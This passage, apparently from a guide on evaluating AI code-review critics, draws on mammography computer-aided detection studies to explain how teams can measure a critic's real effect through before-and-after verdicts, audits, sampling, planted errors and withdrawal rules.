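Some early gains may have come only from reviewers becoming more suspicious. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 that screeners had passed as normal before a cancer appeared. With the software, they caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also called back 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. By the formulas given earlier, their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue (d') hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, while their threshold for calling a woman back (c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45.

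Something similar happened in routine use. Between 1998 and 2002, 43 facilities in three American states performed 429,345 screening mammograms, and seven of the facilities adopted the software. Their results changed as follows:

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Call-backs | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Precision | 4.1% | 3.2% |
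| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Biopsies rose by 19.7%, with no clear gain in detection. The higher sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms taken after adoption were of women with cancer. Again d' stayed almost the same (2.15 before adoption and 2.13 after), and c fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Across all 43 facilities, after adjusting for differences in patients and radiologists, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, so the software may have harmed discrimination too.

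The mix of cancers also shifted. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early and often slow-growing form confined to the milk ducts, made up 28.1% of the cancers found before adoption and 37.4% after. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues explain why this might happen in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (2012). The software marks 98–99% of cancers that show up as tiny calcium deposits, a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, but only 50–89% of the others. A code critic that is especially good at finding one kind of minor bug could draw engineers' attention in the same way.

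*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton et al., 2011) examined 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted the software. The harm looked smaller. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. After adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, the odds of correctly passing a healthy woman were 13% lower with the software, equivalent to specificity falling from 91.9% to about 90.8%. Sensitivity still showed no clear gain, and invasive cancers were no smaller or less advanced with the software.

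The seven early adopters may have been unusual, which would explain why they did worse. The larger study also covers the same states and years, so it isn't independent confirmation. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) notes that the researchers assumed radiologists used the software on every mammogram after adoption. If radiologists sometimes didn't use it, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

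The software did no better with digital mammograms. From 2003 to 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 of them with the software and 129,807 without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. These radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software didn't mark, but they may also have used it on harder cases.

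### Why other studies looked better

The English trial CADET II, described in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader with detection software could match two readers without it. The mammograms of 28,204 women were each read both ways. Two readers found 199 cancers (7.06 per 1,000 women), and one reader with the software found 198 (7.02 per 1,000). Two readers called back 3.4% of the women, while one reader with the software called back 3.9%, or about 140 more women.

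This doesn't contradict the American results, because CADET II had no group with one reader and no software. Azavedo and colleagues report that a second reader usually increases detection by 5–17%. On that basis, one reader alone would have found about 170 to 190 cancers, and the software would have added between 8 and 28. Azavedo and colleagues rated the evidence as insufficient, partly because follow-up was incomplete. The comparison counted only the 227 cancers that at least one of the two methods had found, so the published sensitivities of about 87% are probably too high.

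*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes a study in which 29 radiologists each read 300 digital mammography cases, half of them cancers, first without CAD software and then with it. The software left their ratings unchanged in about 98% of cases. Fourteen radiologists used one product and 15 used another. Among the 14, average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% with the software, and specificity fell from 89% to 87%.

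The first group's software marked 75% of the 150 cancers. An average radiologist in the group missed about 77 of the 150, so the software must have marked at least 39 of the missed ones. With the marks, the radiologist caught only about three more. Most marks are false, so radiologists learn to dismiss them, and here they dismissed many correct ones too.

Study design probably explains part of the difference from routine use. Radiologists in the reader study had to record a decision before they saw any marks, which may have made them reluctant to change it. US rules also required radiologists in ordinary practice to read the image first. But the researchers who produced the 2011 results suggest in Diagnostic Imaging that some radiologists followed the rules less strictly than those in trials do.

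Experience may matter too. Every reader in CADET II had at least six years' experience and read over 5,000 mammograms a year. At the seven American facilities, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year handled nearly half the mammograms. But Yee reports no link between experience and benefit, so this explanation is uncertain.

A learning period doesn't seem to explain much of these results. Leaving out the first three months after adoption at the seven facilities gave similar results, as did leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software in the digital data. A team shouldn't assume that a critic with disappointing results will improve once people get used to it.

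### Newer systems, and a threshold that went out of date

Current AI systems look better in routine use than the older software did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools five non-randomised studies and finds 22% more cancers detected with AI (95% interval 8% to 37%), with little overall change in call-backs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while precision rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Extra suspicion can't explain finding more cancers with fewer false alarms, a pattern the older software didn't show. Other changes over the same period could explain it, though, and the meta-analysis gives the five non-randomised studies its lowest grade for certainty.

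A good system can still start with the wrong threshold. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI at 12 London screening sites in two services, without letting its verdicts affect patients. They had set the threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier. After about two weeks, the AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

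The AI ranked breasts by suspicion as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both the old and new data. The researchers attribute the excess call-backs to several changes, including a newer model of X-ray machine. In the older data, the AI had called back 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those on its predecessor. After they raised the threshold, the AI's call-back rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. The target was to be within two percentage points of the first reader, who called back 4.7% at both services in that period. Only one service met it.

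They noticed the problem from the call-back rate alone, without knowing which women had cancer. A software team can do the same by running its critic silently for a few weeks and comparing the number of objections with the number expected from the test set.

### Recording decisions before and after

The American facilities could measure call-backs and biopsies, but they had no record of what each radiologist thought before seeing the marks. A software team can keep this kind of record. An engineer reads the code change and records a verdict and the location of any error, then sees the critic's report and records a final verdict.

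Suppose engineers do this for 1,000 changes, and later checks establish which ones were flawed. The table uses the critic from the running example and the engineer who catches 60% of errors when working alone. The final verdicts are invented.

| What the critic did | Changes | Engineers right before | Engineers right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objected correctly | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Raised a false alarm | 95 | 91 | 85 |
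| Stayed silent about an error | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Stayed silent about sound work | 855 | 821 | 838 |

The critic helped this team, reducing misses from 20 to 10 and overcalls from 38 to 27. But the engineers also passed two flawed changes that they would have rejected without the critic, apparently because it raised no objection. The critic's 30% precision doesn't measure these effects. It would be the same on a team whose engineers acted on 40 of the false alarms and passed all 10 of the changes with omissions.

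Two verdicts per change take extra time, so the team can ask for them on a tenth of its changes, chosen at random to keep engineers from picking the easy ones. The first verdict may still differ from unaided work, because an engineer who knows the critic's report is coming might read less carefully. For a cleaner comparison, the team can withhold the report on some low-risk changes until the final verdict is in, then let the engineer reopen any change where the critic found a problem.

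Each record should include the model and prompt versions, the threshold, the stated confidence, the kind of error and the time spent. Versions matter because suppliers update their models, and a team that doesn't log updates may blame its engineers for a change caused by the critic. Eisemann and colleagues allowed updates during their German study, and the supplier monitored the AI's predictions as they came in.

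### Auditing objections

To measure overcalls and wrongly dismissed objections, a second engineer has to check a sample of accepted and dismissed objections without knowing the first engineer's decisions or the critic's stated confidence. OpenAI reports the share of Codex's comments that code authors act on, but that figure can't replace this check.

Some dismissed objections deserve more attention than others. Suppose engineers dismissed 100 objections in a month, 20 of which had high confidence or severity. The auditor checks all 20 and finds that 4 were right. The auditor also checks a random 20 of the other 80 and finds that 1 was right, which suggests that about 4 of the 80 were. Engineers therefore wrongly dismissed an estimated 8 of the 100, or 8%. Dividing the 5 correct objections by the 40 checked would give 12.5%, which is too high because the auditor checked all of the objections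 with high confidence or severity but only a quarter of the rest.

The value of a second look depends on what people knew the first time. In the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, a second look found 11 more cancers, but the first readers hadn't seen the AI's flags. An engineer who tested the critic's objection before dismissing it is more likely to have been right the first time.

### Sampling the work that drew no objection

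Auditing the critic's objections can't reveal problems that both the critic and the engineer missed. To find those, someone has to review a random sample of unflagged changes as if the critic didn't exist.

In the running example, about 1.2% of unflagged changes are flawed. A sample of 100 will contain about one error on average, but about 30% of such samples will contain none:

(1 − 0.012)^100 ≈ 0.30.

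A clean sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence. If n checked changes contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 300 means the rate is probably below 1%, which could still be nearly 100 errors a year for a team with 10,000 unflagged changes a year.

Noticing a shift in the rate takes even more work. If the rate doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%, the team would have to check about 700 changes to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A small team can't check that many every month. It can combine several months of samples, but then it will notice the problem later.

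The auditor will also miss some errors. If an auditor catches 60% of errors and finds none in a sample of 300, that only shows that the true error rate is probably below about 1.7%. Giving the auditor more time or using two auditors makes the check more sensitive, but also makes each item more expensive to audit.

The critic's scores can help the auditor find more errors. With the bell curves assumed earlier, the 100 unflagged changes just below the threshold contain 5 of the 10 omissions, and the other 765 contain the remaining 5. If the auditor checks 50 from each group, the sample will contain 2.8 errors on average, compared with 1.2 in an ordinary sample of 100. The team must weight the two groups by their real sizes, as with dismissed objections. The estimate of the overall error rate is no more precise than with an ordinary sample, because the auditor checks fewer changes from the larger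 group. But the team gets more than twice as many examples of what the critic misses, which it can use to improve the critic.

### Planting errors in real work

Errors that the critic misses are too rare in ordinary work for the team to measure quickly how often engineers catch them, so the team can plant some. It inserts known errors into sound changes, keeps the changes whose errors the critic fails to report, and sends them through normal review.

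If engineers catch 30 of 50 planted errors that the critic does not report, their sensitivity on work without an objection is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. Repeating the test every few months could reveal a large drop in attention, but not a small one. The team can also plant errors that the critic does report, to see whether engineers dismiss correct objections.

The figure applies only to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Planting ten errors per 1,000 changes also raises the base rate, from 5% to 6% on one team but from 1% to 2% on a team with better code. Engineers who notice may become more suspicious, as the Swedish radiologists apparently did when half their cases were cancers. They might also waste time on a planted fault or start to assume any strange line is a test.

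The team should tell engineers that it sometimes plants errors, without saying where. It needs an automatic block that stops a planted error from reaching users even if the engineer approves the change. It should also leave changes with planted errors out of the critic's ordinary precision figures and out of any data used to recalibrate it.

### Signs of trouble

Most warning signs have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one. The team therefore needs a second measurement to tell them apart.

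| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision falls | Fewer real errors, a new type of work, or an updated critic | False alarms per 1,000 sound changes; results on a fixed test set |
| Objections suddenly increase | More real errors, or a threshold that no longer suits the work | Precision of the new objections |
| Engineers dismiss fewer objections | A better critic, or engineers who check less | An audit of accepted objections |
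| Reviews take less time | Easier work, practice, or less careful reading | Sensitivity to planted errors, especially where the critic is silent |
| Confidence is wrong for one kind of error | A new kind of code, or too few examples to judge | More labelled objections of that kind |

A fall in precision is easy to misread because it can have several causes. In the opening example, precision fell only because the base rate was lower; the critic still raised false alarms on 10% of sound changes. If that rate had risen to 20%, the critic would have been struggling with the new work. Running the critic again on the same test set shows whether the critic itself has changed. The team should keep that set private so that nobody can train the critic on it.

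Suppose a team's dashboard shows that engineers now dismiss 50% of the critic's objections, down from 70%. The dashboard would look the same whether or not the critic had improved, but an audit can help distinguish the two cases. If the audit shows that half of all objections are now right, the engineers are probably responding to a better critic. If only 30% are right, engineers are now accepting at least 20 false objections out of every 100 raised.

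Much of what a dashboard shows is noise. If a team makes 200 changes a week, the critic will raise about 27 objections, and its measured precision could easily fall between 13% and 47% by chance alone. Kelly and colleagues also saw large differences from week to week. A team that tracks 20 measures, each with a 5% weekly chance of a false warning, will get about one false warning a week and may learn to ignore warnings. Monthly figures are steadier, and a team should check a surprising result on a new sample before changing anything.

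Smaller groups of objections take even longer to check. If a critic gives 70% confidence to 25 objections about database code and 14 are right (56%), the gap could be due to chance. The same percentages from 100 objections would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking each subgroup for their screening AI would require 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

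### Recalibrate, change the threshold or withdraw

The team should recalibrate the critic when it still ranks objections well but its stated confidence is consistently too high or too low. If only the base rate has changed, the team can use the base-rate correction. Otherwise it needs new labelled objections from the current work. If the problem affects only database code, the team should correct the confidence only for that code.

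The threshold needs changing when the confidence is accurate but the critic objects too often or too rarely for the team's needs, perhaps because errors now have more serious consequences or engineers have less time. If the threshold is a raw score, as in Kelly's study, a change in the work can also make it wrong. The team should first try the new threshold on stored reports to see which past objections would disappear and how many of those were right.

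Neither remedy helps when the critic can no longer tell flawed work from sound work. The team can then improve the critic, restrict it to the kinds of work where it still performs well, or withdraw it. The team should also withdraw a critic that performs well alone but leads to worse decisions, for example because engineers have stopped reading the code it doesn't flag, and a better message about what the lack of a flag means hasn't helped.

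Counting real misses will rarely show quickly whether the critic should be withdrawn. Suppose engineers miss 20 errors per 1,000 changes without the critic and 10 with it. Even for a difference this large, the team would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, and someone would have to find all the misses. With the mammography software, a firm answer about sensitivity would have taken about 750,000 mammograms. The team therefore has to act on weaker evidence, such as planted errors, audits and the time engineers spend.

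Before introducing the critic, an organization should decide what evidence would be enough to withdraw or suspend it. For example, it might withdraw the critic from any type of work where, after six months, engineers catch no more planted errors with it than without it. A severe failure, such as a false objection that leads an engineer to remove a security check, could justify immediately suspending the critic for that type of work.

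A rule made in advance also protects the team from keeping the critic out of habit or because they have already spent money on it. The results from the seven American facilities appeared in 2007, but by 2012 radiologists were using the software on most screening mammograms, and insurers were still paying extra for it.

The team can keep running a withdrawn critic without showing its objections to the engineers. It stores the objections and compares them with the engineers' own verdicts and with later failures. If an improved version finds errors that people are missing, the team can bring the critic back. Engineers must know that they are now reviewing alone, and the team should keep planting errors for a while, since people who have come to rely on a critic may not return to careful reading at once.
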